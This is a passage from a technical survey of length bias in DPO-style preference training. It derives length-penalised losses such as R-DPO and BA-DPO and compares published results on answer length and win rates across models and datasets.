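| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 49.0% | 44.7% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AttentionPO | 60.8% | 58.3% | 7.19 | 52.1% |

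For the base model, the raw win rate rose and the length-controlled win rate fell, as would happen if its answers got longer. Longer answers would be unsurprising, since nothing in the totals restrains length.

The large gain for the Instruct model may not depend much on attention. Prompting the model to score parts of each response in words instead gave a length-controlled win rate of 58.0%, even though only a sixth of the training pairs were usable. Combining attention from all layers gave 54.8%. Three quite different sets of weights beat DPO by at least 5 points, so some of the gain may come from shared settings, such as a $\beta$ of 0.005. A run with uniform weights and the same settings would show how much of the gain comes from those settings.

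Unequal weights also break the link to the RLHF objective, because the weighted sum is no longer the log-ratio of the whole response. The paper acknowledges this and bounds the distance between the model it derives and the true optimum. The bound grows with the largest deviation of any weight from the average weight. The distance cannot be greater than 1, but with weights as uneven as those measured, the bound exceeds 20 even if no token's log-ratio passes 0.01, so it gives no assurance in practice.

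Token weights can also come from an estimated reward for each token. In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) multiply $\beta$ at each position by a function of this reward, which they derive from DPO's implicit reward. They report gains of up to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 over the best competing method. The weights do not sum to a fixed total for either response, so their effect on length depends on which tokens receive high rewards.

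## Adding a length term to the margin

R-DPO, proposed by Park and colleagues in their study of DPO's long answers, adds a term to the margin that depends only on the lengths of the two responses. Like DPO, it gives all tokens in a pair the same weight. The term takes one line of code to add, but its sign is easy to get wrong.

### From a length penalty to the loss

The derivation follows DPO's own, except that the objective now charges the model $\alpha$ for every token it writes:

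$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

This is the RLHF objective with $r - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r$, so the best model has the same form as before:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big]\Big)$$

Solving for the reward moves the penalty to the other side of the equation, where its sign changes:

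$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \alpha|y| + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels between the two responses, as in DPO, and the margin becomes

$$m = \beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)\big] + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

The margin predicts which response the judge preferred, and the length term supplies part of that prediction without any change in the model. If the longer response won, the term already accounts for some of the result, so the model has less to learn, even though the plus sign looks like a bonus for long chosen responses. If the shorter one won, the model also has to offset the term.

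At the first training step, all log-ratios are zero. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a chosen response that is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one then gives a margin of +2 and a pair weight of 0.12. One that is 200 tokens shorter gives a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88. DPO would give both pairs a weight of 0.5. Park and colleagues describe the term as a learning rate for each pair that is higher when the chosen response is shorter.

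The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) starts from the correct penalised objective but then subtracts the length term in the loss. The minus sign swaps the two weights in the example, and the loss then corresponds to an objective that rewards the model by $\alpha$ for every token, so code that copied this formula would train the model to write more.

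### What changes and what does not

The lengths do not depend on the model's parameters, so the new term has no gradient of its own. The token coefficients are still $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ and $-\beta\sigma(-m)$, and only $m$ has changed. R-DPO therefore gives all tokens in a pair coefficients of the same size, whereas length-normalised DPO gives larger coefficients to the tokens of the shorter response. For responses of 400 and 100 tokens, with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, R-DPO's coefficients have size 0.0047 at the first step if the longer response won and 0.095 if the shorter one did.

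In the earlier example, the long response passed eight plausible stopping points, and the two labellings of the pair pushed the end token's score by −0.06 and +0.06 under DPO. Under R-DPO they push it by −0.006 and +0.114, so the model learns to stop sooner even with equal numbers of both labellings.

The length term can also offset likelihood displacement. For pair A (long response chosen) and pair B (short response chosen), the difference in margins is now

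$$m_A - m_B = (L-S)\,\big[\beta\,(a+b) + 2\alpha\big]$$

where $a$ and $b$ are again the average changes per chosen and rejected token. With falls of 0.02 and 0.08 at $\beta = 0.1$, DPO gave pair A more than ten times the weight of pair B. An $\alpha$ of 0.005 makes the bracket zero, and both pairs get a weight of 0.18. The same $\alpha$ is too strong at the start of the run, when nothing has drifted yet and the weights are 0.18 for pair A and 0.82 for pair B. A fixed $\alpha$ can cancel the tilt only at one point in training.

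R-DPO fails the random-label test. With coin-flip labels, the loss is lowest where the whole margin is zero, which now requires the longer response to have the lower log-ratio. If the data compared every possible response, the best model would be

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{-\alpha|y|/\beta}$$

At $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, every extra token multiplies a response's relative probability by 0.905. If the reference model had a 1% chance of stopping at every position, it would write 100 tokens on average, and the model that minimizes the loss would average fewer than 10. At $\beta = 0.5$, that model would average 34. This built-in preference for short answers depends on $\alpha/\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ without lowering $\alpha$ strengthens it.

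An experiment in *BA-DPO* shows that a constant in the margin can move a real model in this way, although it concerns names, not length. After DPO, a small model signed its answers with a woman's first name with a probability of 96%. The researchers then trained it on pairs of answers that differed only in the signature, including each pair in both orders so that the labels carried no information. They added to the margin a constant calculated to bring the probability to 50%, but after 1,000 steps it had fallen only to 74%. A larger constant, calibrated on earlier runs, brought it to 50% on average.

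### Results on dialogues and summaries

Park and colleagues tested R-DPO on Pythia-2.8B, with $\alpha = 0.01$ for the Helpful and Harmless dialogues and 0.05 for the Reddit summaries. The R-DPO models still wrote somewhat longer responses than the supervised model, but were much closer to it in length than the DPO models were. The two values of $\alpha$ differ less in effect than in size, because lengths vary more in the dialogues. If the lengths of the two responses in a pair were unrelated, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 104 tokens in the dialogues and 19 in the summaries. The term would then typically shift the margin by about 1 in both.

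For the win rates, GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each model with the chosen answers in the data. The penalty made answers much shorter, and win rates rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, with neither change statistically significant. That is a fairly good result with a judge that tends to favour long answers. (The penalties on the summaries were much heavier here, at 0.2 and 0.5.)

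Comparing the models at equal length is more informative, because DPO can also produce shorter answers with a large $\beta$, which holds the model close to the reference in every respect. R-DPO models with a smaller $\beta$ matched the average length of DPO models at $\beta = 0.5$, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on the dialogues and 15% higher on the summaries. The R-DPO models had also moved further from the reference model. Unlike a large $\beta$, a length term therefore restrains the model's length while letting it change in other ways.

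Park and colleagues also compared a DPO run with an R-DPO run ($\alpha = 0.1$) on dialogue over two passes through the data. Within the first tenth of a pass, DPO's answers became almost twice as long as the supervised model's, and its win rate peaked. The R-DPO run improved steadily and ended with a higher win rate than the DPO run, answers little more than half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO first exploits the judge's bias toward longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features. The curves are consistent with this explanation, but they come from one small model and one dataset.

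### When training runs in rounds

In each round of iterative DPO, the model writes new answers, a reward model or another judge ranks them, and the model trains on the resulting pairs. Each round usually uses the latest model as the reference, so nothing pulls the length of the answers back toward that of the original model's.

A small bias can compound in this setting. Suppose the judge's score includes a bonus of $b$ per token. If every round reached its ideal solution, the bonus would multiply a response's relative probability by $e^{b|y|/\beta}$ each time, adding to the tilt already in the reference. A penalty of $\alpha = b$ would cancel the bonus in every round, but a larger penalty would also compound, making answers progressively shorter.

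In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds, with a 34-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Without a length penalty, the average AlpacaEval 2 answer grew from 1,376 characters in the starting model to about 5,600 by the third round, and the long answers contained meaningless repetition. With R-DPO's length term at $\alpha = 0.02$ from the second round on, the average was 2,045 characters.

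| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| DPO, one round | 29.6% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | 45.5% | 57.6% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds with penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

The penalty improved every score except the raw win rate, which favors longer responses. One round of plain DPO still did best on Arena-Hard. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. The penalty may have caused this drop by shortening the model's written reasoning, but the repeated training could equally be the cause, since the paper gives no GSM8K score for three rounds without the penalty.

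A penalty can also act on the labels and leave the loss alone. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, introduced DICE, in which a DPO-trained model ranks its own answers. It writes 16 answers to each prompt and scores each one by

$$\beta\,\rho(y) - \alpha|y|$$

with $|y|$ in characters. The answer with the highest score becomes the chosen response and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response, and ordinary DPO then trains on the pairs. The minus sign is correct here, because this score decides which answer wins, whereas the margin in R-DPO explains a judge's decision after the fact.

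With $\alpha = 0$, the chosen responses were 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones on average. A random search for the $\alpha$ that brings this gap closest to zero settled on 0.023, which gave a gap of −21. The search only relabels answers that the model has already written, so it costs far less than a training run for every candidate $\alpha$. The results after one round with Zephyr-7B, trained on its own answers alone, show how much the value matters:

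| $\alpha$ | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |

Doubling the penalty cut the average length by more than half and eliminated most of the gain. A zero gap is the right target only if long answers are no better than short ones on average. Otherwise, forcing the gap to zero mislabels some pairs.

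### Learning the size of the bias

BA-DPO learns the length term during training. It assumes that an annotator responds to a perceived reward, the answer's real quality plus a bias $\theta$ if the answer has some attribute that the user has named in advance. For length, a response has the attribute if it contains at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner. With $\delta = 1$ for such a response and $\delta = 0$ for any other, the margin is

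$$m = \beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)\big] + \theta\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)$$

The subscript on $\rho_\theta$ still refers to the model's parameters, not to the bias. Training adjusts the model and the bias together. The bias rises in proportion to the pair weight when the much longer response wins, and falls when it loses. It settles where the increases and decreases balance.

In MultiPref, a dataset of human judgments, 59% of judgments compared responses with such a difference in length, and the longer response won 73% of those. If the model learned nothing, the bias would settle at 0.99, where the sigmoid gives 73%. The learned values were lower because the model's own margins explain some of the wins. At a bias of 0.8, a pair starts with a weight of 0.31 if the much longer response won and 0.69 if it lost. Unlike R-DPO's term, this offset is the same for a gap of 150 tokens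 as for one of 1,500.

BA-DPO also avoids R-DPO's failure on the random-label test. With random labels, the longer response wins half the time, so the bias stays near zero and the loss reduces to plain DPO.

When length is named as the attribute, the method assumes that any preference for length shared by all the annotators is a bias, and this assumption cannot be tested with the data. *BA-DPO* proves that the judgments determine how annotators' biases differ from one another, but not their shared level. Adding a constant to the implicit reward of every response with the attribute, and subtracting it from every annotator's bias, leaves all predictions unchanged. So if all the annotators like long answers, the labels fit equally well whether long answers are better or the annotators share a bias.

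In practice, how the preference is split between the bias and the model depends on how fast each learns. The model starts at the reference and the bias starts at zero, but the bias has a learning rate of 0.01, against 0.0000005 for the smallest model, so it learns the preference first. When the researchers made the model learn four times as fast in a run on the signature data, BA-DPO removed 72% of the shift towards women's names instead of 93%, although the learned bias was almost identical. BA-DPO also removed about half of the length that DPO had added.

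The length attribute also belongs to a pair and not to a single response, as the paper acknowledges. For example, with answers of 100, 140 and 200 words, BA-DPO treats the first two as equally long, and likewise the last two, because the lengths in each pair differ by less than a factor of 1.5. Yet it applies the full bias between the 100-word and 200-word answers. No score for individual answers can reproduce this, so the derivation from a penalised reward doesn't carry over exactly.

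### Setting the penalty without punishing necessary length

Reading the margin as quality plus a judge's bias also gives a way to choose $\alpha$ in R-DPO. For two equally good answers that differ by 200 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 corresponds to a judge who picks the longer one 88% of the time, and an $\alpha$ of 0.002 to a judge who does so 60% of the time. Testing the judge on padded answers that add no facts, like those in *Judging the Judges*, would measure this preference directly.

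Too large a value can reverse a well-founded preference. If judges prefer the longer response with probability $p$, the best difference in implicit rewards is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \alpha\,(L-S)$$

Suppose one answer is 500 tokens longer because the question needs them, and 95% of judges prefer it. At $\alpha = 0.002$, the best difference is +1.9 in favour of the longer answer. At $\alpha = 0.01$, it is −2.1, so the model learns to favour the shorter answer, which only 5% of judges preferred.

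One remedy is to make the penalty depend on the prompt, for example by dividing the response's length by $L_0(x)$, the normal length for that prompt. With a penalty of $|y|/L_0(x)$, 300 extra tokens shift the margin by 3 when 100 tokens are normal and by 0.3 when 1,000 are. Penalizing only the tokens beyond $L_0(x)$ would also work, since the derivation holds for any function of the prompt and response. Subtracting $L_0(x)$ from every length has no effect in R-DPO, because both responses share the prompt and the baseline cancels.

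Reinforcement learning offers two working examples of such penalties:

- *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) scales each reward by the ratio of the answer's length to that of a much larger model's answer to the same prompt. Together with a stronger KL penalty, this gave average answers of 1,220 tokens on a Russian version of Arena-Hard, against 2,010 for a DPO model, and a slightly higher score (86.0 against 85.6).
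- The Adaptive Length Penalty, which *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes, multiplies the charge per token by the share of attempts at a question that the model gets right. With eight attempts per question, a question that it always solves carries eight times the charge of one that it solves once. R-DPO could set $\alpha$ for each prompt in the same way, provided that a program can check the answers.

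The value of any length penalty needs testing on answers that the trained model writes. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a penalty that worked from one that went too far or moved the bias elsewhere. This limit applies to DICE's criterion of a zero length gap unless someone also tests the resulting model. In their reinforcement-learning runs on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a length penalty shortened answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on the open-ended questions of TriviaQA. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a multiple-choice test alone would have missed the problem.

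R-DPO can fail in a similar way. In one run in *BA-DPO*, an $\alpha$ of 0.02 cut answers to 138 tokens, less than half the reference model's length, but the model used more Markdown formatting than it did with DPO. Lamparth and colleagues recommend starting from at least two models and reporting changes in confidence and sycophancy alongside length and correctness. For length, the test prompts should include some that need long answers, because the average score on mostly simple questions can improve while answers to hard ones lose necessary steps.

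## What makes preference-trained models write longer

Preference training can lengthen answers because of the preference pairs, the loss, or the starting model's existing tendencies. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes the lengthening to a surplus of long responses among the chosen ones. That surplus predicts that answers will get longer but not by how much, and in the first study of the problem, the size of the increase was unexpected.

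### A small gap in the data and a doubling in the output

Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on dialogues whose chosen responses averaged about 80 tokens, only four more than the rejected ones. That gap is about a twentieth of a standard deviation, yet the model's answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the training data.

To find out why DPO-trained models write longer, Park and colleagues compared the implicit rewards of the dataset's own responses with those of answers the trained model had written. Reward had little or no correlation with length in the dataset's responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward in the model's answers. They conclude that DPO, like ordinary RLHF, has a reward that is sound on text like the training data but unreliable elsewhere, and that the model exploits the unreliable part. This surprised them,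 because DPO never scores new text during training.

The result for the dataset is a problem for explanations that rely on gradient weighting alone. DPO gives extra weight to pairs with long chosen responses only if implicit rewards vary with length on the training pairs. Write $r_w(n)$ and $r_l(n)$ for the average implicit reward of chosen and rejected responses with $n$ tokens. For a long response of $L$ tokens and a short one of $S$, the margins under the two labellings differ by

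$$m_A - m_B = \big[r_w(L) - r_w(S)\big] + \big[r_l(L) - r_l(S)\big]$$

where pair A has the long response chosen and pair B the short one. If neither reward changes with length, the difference is zero and both pairs get the same weight. Park and colleagues' measurements are close to that case, so likelihood displacement probably did not tilt the weights much in this run. The timing also counts against saturation, since the answers grew early, when margins had had little time to build up.

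The result for the model's own answers is weaker evidence than it looks. The log-ratio, averaged over a model's own outputs, equals the KL divergence from the reference model, and each position's expected contribution is zero or positive. Implicit rewards on these outputs therefore tend to grow with length once the model has moved away from the reference, whatever it has learned about length. *BA-DPO* measured a divergence of 0.033 per token in one of its DPO models. At $\beta = 0.1$, a typical 100-token answer from that model would have an implicit reward of 0.33, and a 400-token answer would have 1.32. The same correlation appeared in the length-penalised models of Park and colleagues, whose answers were much closer in length to the supervised model's.

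The implicit reward is computed from the model's own probabilities, so it is not a separate cause of the model's behaviour. If a model becomes more likely to write a long answer, the implicit reward of that answer rises by definition. The study shows that DPO can take a model to lengths that are rare in its training data, where the preference pairs do little to constrain it. A small change in the probability of stopping is enough to cause this shift.

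Answers can grow longer even when the loss does not sum over tokens. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model gives each answer a single score, and Singhal and colleagues still traced the growth in length to those scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that trained preference models can rely on surface features, including length, that people do not favour. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with human preferences.

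The form of the loss can still matter a great deal. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, the SamPO paper, also tested a hybrid that adds ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses to DPO. For Pythia-2.8B on the dialogues, the hybrid's answers averaged 41 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO under a limit of 256. GPT-4 preferred the hybrid's answers to the supervised model's 86% of the time, compared with 74% for DPO's. The hybrid also wrote less than DPO in the other three settings:

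| Model and data | DPO, tokens | DPO plus supervised training, tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pythia-2.8B, dialogues | 250 | 41 |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries | 54 | 41 |
| Tülu 2 13B, UltraFeedback | 372 | 308 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 422 | 380 |

DPO and the hybrid trained on the same pairs, so the pairs alone do not explain DPO's very long dialogue answers. The hybrid's supervised term trains the model to stop where each chosen response stops, although it does not compare lengths. DPO gives a weaker signal about stopping because it raises the probability of stopping at the end of the chosen response and lowers it at the end of the rejected one, and these effects largely cancel. This may explain why the hybrid wrote less, but not why its dialogue answers were only about half as long as the average chosen response.

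### Sorting UltraFeedback by length

The SamPO paper also tried to isolate the effect of length by selecting two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen response was always the longer one in the first subset and always the shorter one in the second. Tülu 2 13B was trained on each subset and on the full dataset, using both DPO and SamPO. The average in the table covers five benchmarks, including GSM8K and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

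| Training | GSM8K | IFEval | Average of five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 40.6 | 37.2 | 49.7 |
| DPO, longer response chosen | 41.2 | 37.9 | 51.0 |
| DPO, shorter response chosen | 34.5 | 6.0 | 40.6 |
| DPO, all pairs | 42.6 | 43.8 | 52.0 |
| SamPO, longer response chosen | 42.6 | 38.0 | 50.8 |
| SamPO, shorter response chosen | 41.7 | 33.9 | 49.7 |
| SamPO, all pairs | 42.7 | 44.1 | 52.8 |

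The paper interprets the collapse on the second subset as a sign that DPO underestimates the rewards of short chosen responses. But it does not report how long the models' answers were in this experiment, so the results don't directly measure verbosity.

A simpler explanation is that DPO learned to prefer short answers from the second subset, where every pair favours the shorter one. This could lead a model to stop too early, which would lower benchmark scores more than writing too much, because a truncated answer often leaves out the right result that a rambling one can still contain. IFEval alone accounts for 6.4 of the 10.4 points between the two DPO averages. Some of its instructions set a minimum length, but a score of 6% suggests a more general failure, and sample outputs would show what went wrong.

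The paper's reward curves have a similar problem because they track the implicit reward on one shared test set while the models train on different subsets. Chosen responses in UltraFeedback tend to be longer, so a model that has learned to prefer short answers would have low margins on that test set under any loss.

The two subsets differ in more than length. A short answer may win mainly because the longer one has an obvious fault, so it need not be very good. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO's performance depends mostly on the quality of the chosen responses and much less on that of the rejected ones. If the short winners are worse answers, a model trained on them would do worse for that reason alone.

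Labelling errors could also be unevenly distributed. *When Data is the Algorithm* checked preference datasets with an independent reward model, whose preferences matched the labels on only 70–80% of pairs in UltraFeedback and three other datasets. If mismatches are more common in pairs where the shorter answer won, those pairs have noisier labels.

So the split does not isolate length, but it does show that SamPO is much less sensitive to this kind of sorting, since the gap between the two subsets shrinks from 10.4 points to 1.0. This fits the earlier stopping-point example, in which SamPO's effect on the end token was a quarter as strong as DPO's. SamPO's average on the second subset, 49.73, is almost the same as the starting model's 49.69, so it avoided the damage but brought no overall gain. A cleaner test would match the subsets on UltraFeedback's quality scores and report output lengths.

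### The starting model

On the full UltraFeedback dataset, DPO lengthened Tülu 2 13B's answers from 262 tokens to 372, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's only went from 421 to 422. The SamPO paper suggests that Llama's answer length was stable because the model had already been through supervised training, RLHF and DPO, whereas the Tülu model had only had supervised training.

Other experiments with the same Llama model suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Liu and colleagues, also training on UltraFeedback, found that its answers grew from 326 to 393 tokens (21%), while Chen and colleagues found that they shrank by 2% at DPO's best setting. The starting lengths of 421 and 326 tokens also differ, although both papers measured the same model on AlpacaEval 2, so the generation settings or the counting method must have differed. Earlier preference training may make a model's answer length more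 stable, but it does not stop the length from changing.

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* compares twelve losses from two starting points, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a Llama 3 model with only supervised training. The table shows answer lengths in tokens and Arena-Hard win rates for five of the losses.

| Training | Supervised start, length | Win rate | Instruct start, length | Win rate |
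|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,254 | 9.9% | 580 | 37.6% |
| DPO | 921 | 38.5% | 533 | 54.0% |
| R-DPO | 731 | 28.7% | 524 | 55.0% |
| SimPO | 796 | 47.0% | 505 | 54.9% |
| ORPO | 594 | 17.3% | 540 | 44.6% |
| CPO | 1,588 | 36.0% | 631 | 52.1% |

Across all twelve losses, answers ranged from 516 to 1,588 tokens when training started from the supervised model, but only from 505 to 631 when it started from the Instruct model. The choice of loss therefore mattered far more for the supervised model, whose behavior was less settled. DPO shortened answers from both starting points, so it does not generally make models write more.

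CPO was the only loss that lengthened answers from both, as its form predicts. It sums log-probabilities without subtracting a reference model's, and the earlier calculation showed that such a loss gets nearly all its gradient from pairs in which the longer response won.

When training started from the supervised model, two other losses, TDPO and TI-DPO, kept answers within 2% of their original length, but win rates also stayed near the original 10%. These losses seem to have preserved length mainly by changing the model very little, so an unchanged length doesn't necessarily mean that a loss corrects length bias.

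### Several losses on one human dataset

*BA-DPO* (September 2026) has the best-controlled recent comparison of methods. It used 30,847 judgments from MultiPref, excluding ties. Every method had the same data, implementation, starting checkpoint and $\beta$ of 0.1, and was run three times. Before preference training, each model had supervised training on the responses that most annotators preferred.

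Besides counting tokens, the paper tested how well each model's implicit reward predicted held-out judgments. It calculated accuracy separately for pairs in which one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other and for pairs closer in length. The "accuracy gap" in the table is the accuracy on the first group minus the accuracy on the second. The longer answer won 73% of the pairs in the first group, so a model that had learned to favour length would have a positive gap.

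| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, tokens | Accuracy gap | Llama-3.1-8B, tokens | Accuracy gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before preference training | 289 | n/a | 310 | n/a |
| DPO | 385 | +0.126 | 378 | +0.095 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 341 | +0.019 | 344 | +0.034 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | +0.088 | 383 | +0.061 |

DPO lengthened answers by 33% in the small model and 22% in the larger one. In a third model, Mistral-7B, answers grew from 313 tokens to 395. Developers had already instruction-tuned the Llama and Mistral models, so instruction tuning alone does not prevent DPO from lengthening answers.

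The small model mostly learned to predict length. In a related set of runs, its accuracy after DPO was 64% on pairs of unequal length but 52% on pairs of equal length, barely better than guessing. A preference for length in the labels could easily outweigh such a weak signal about quality.

R-DPO removed 77% of DPO's added length in the Qwen model and 89% in Llama, but it also reversed the preference for longer answers. In a single run, the R-DPO version of the small model was right on 47% of pairs with unequal lengths. If its errors were unrelated to the labels, it favoured the longer answer about 43% of the time, compared with 80% for DPO. The size of the penalty explains this reversal. At $\alpha = 0.005$, a difference of 200 tokens shifts the margin by 1.0, which is enough to account for a 73% win rate. A per-token penalty overcorrects the most unequal pairs because it keeps growing with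 the length difference, while the annotators' preference hardly grew. The longer answer won about 71% of the time at a word ratio of at least 1.25 and 74% at a ratio of at least 3.

Even with the preference reversed, both R-DPO models wrote slightly more than before preference training. BA-DPO removed only about half of DPO's added length, although the small model's accuracy gap was close to zero. As in Park and colleagues' study, a model's ranking of existing answers poorly predicts how much it will write. Some of the remaining added length may be useful, because longer answers are sometimes better.

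SamPO's answers were 36 tokens longer than DPO's in the small model, well outside the variation between runs. The 5-token difference in the 8-billion-parameter model was not clearly outside that variation. On UltraFeedback, SamPO had usually produced shorter answers than DPO. One possible reason for the reversal is that SamPO counts fewer tokens in pairs of unequal length, so their margins grow more slowly and they influence training for longer. If most of those pairs favour the longer answer, the model can move further toward longer answers. The SamPO models did move further from the reference model, with a divergence of 0.044 per token in the small model, compared with 0.033 for DPO.

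In the same data, annotators favoured Markdown about as strongly as length, with odds of about 2.7 to 1 for each. DPO added 96 tokens to the small model's answers, but after correcting for this change in length, it raised the share of answers with Markdown only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs. Equally strong preferences in the labels can therefore change behaviour by different amounts. This may be partly because 59% of judgments compared answers of clearly unequal length, while only 26% compared an answer with Markdown to one without. Also, unlike with formatting, the model can carry on at many points in an answer, so small changes in the probability of stopping add up.

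### When the data favour short answers

The strength of the length signal in a dataset depends on which models wrote the pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined datasets in which a stronger model writes the chosen response and a weaker one writes the rejected response. When Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, the combination *Limite 1B* used, the chosen response was longer in 81% of pairs, with a median difference of 524 characters. Replacing the 32B model with a 4B one made almost no difference. In a preference mix for the OLMo 2 1B model, the chosen response was longer in only 55% of pairs.

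Length bias also depends on the labeller. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick out the correct solution to a GSM8K word problem when that solution was either concise or rewritten to be at least two to three times as long. A DeBERTa reward model did so 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. Four models based on Qwen and Llama did better by 7 to 25 percentage points when it was concise, so training on their labels could teach a model to write shorter responses instead.

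Several groups have deliberately built pairs that do so. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and much of it is unnecessary. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solve each of 1,389 mathematics problems 16 times. They kept the 988 problems that it solved every time. The shortest solution became the chosen response and the longest became the rejected one, so both were correct and differed mainly in length. After 50 updates on about 400 pairs, the results were:

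| Training | Learning rate | MATH-500, tokens | GSM8K, tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | n/a | 4,223 | 1,677 |
| Supervised, on the short solutions | 0.00001 | 3,844 | 805 |
| DPO | 0.000005 | 2,823 | 1,059 |
| ORPO | 0.000005 | 3,137 | 988 |
| SimPO | 0.0000005 | 3,750 | 1,687 |
| LCPO | 0.000005 | 2,033 | 796 |

DPO doubled the length of Pythia's answers, but it can also shorten a model's answers when the preference pairs favour brevity. With such pairs, DPO cut length by 33% on MATH-500 and 37% on GSM8K, with accuracy within about one point of the original on both. SimPO on GSM8K was the only case in which answers did not get shorter.

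LCPO, the method that Hong and colleagues propose, drops the reference model and works with each response's average token probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LCPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right), \qquad p = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big)$$

LCPO's token coefficient has magnitude $\sigma(-m)/\big(|y|(1-p)\big)$, which equals SimPO's coefficient with $\beta = 1/(1-p)$, or about 5.5 when tokens have an average log-probability of −0.2. LCPO divides by length and still produced the largest length reductions, so a model trained with length normalisation can still learn a length preference that is consistent across the training pairs.

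Hong and colleagues attribute the differences between methods to how each loss converges. But LCPO's learning rate was ten times SimPO's, which could explain much of the gap between the two. SimPER, another loss, used the same low rate as SimPO and also changed length very little.

Truncation complicates the comparison further. The training context was limited to 2,300 tokens, and many of the longest solutions must have exceeded that. If the software simply cut them off, the rejected responses often lacked an ending, while many of the chosen ones had one. This difference would strongly affect when the model learned to stop, and it would come from the data preparation.

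Changing the pairs while keeping LCPO fixed also changed output length, and outputs were generally longer when the chosen solutions were longer. The original pairs had chosen solutions averaging 2,232 tokens and gave outputs averaging 2,033 tokens on MATH-500. For pairs from problems that the model solved only sometimes, the averages were 3,637 and 2,468. For pairs from problems that it never solved, they were 3,681 and 3,130. Even this last set, in which every chosen solution was wrong, gave outputs 26% shorter than the original model's. A mixture of all three types was an exception to the pattern, with shorter chosen solutions than the pairs from sometimes-solved problems (3,270 tokens) but longer outputs (2,954).

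The shortening also carried over to other subjects. After LCPO training on mathematics alone, the same model's answers fell from 1,858 tokens to 835 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 9,237 to 4,301 on graduate-level science questions. The model had evidently learned to finish sooner in general, which supports the assumption in the stopping-point example that updates in one context affect stopping in others.

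Preference pairs can shorten answers even when they aren't explicitly selected by length. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for points where a reasoning model abandoned one approach for another, then had it continue with the abandoned approach. If the continuation reached the correct answer, it became the chosen response, and the original text after the switch became the rejected one. Training on these pairs with a SimPO-style loss cut average token use by 19% to 35% on four models and raised average accuracy by 2 to 4 points. It also cut tokens on programming problems by 16% to 24%, although all the training problems were mathematical.

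A dataset can also make a model's answers shorter by accident. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) used synthetic pairs to update a model's knowledge. Plain DPO cut answers from 28 words to 15 because many rejected responses were long and correct, and lowering their probability also made the model less likely to give reasons. The paper's own method, designed to remove such style differences, made the model much more verbose.

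### Training settings, length limits and judges

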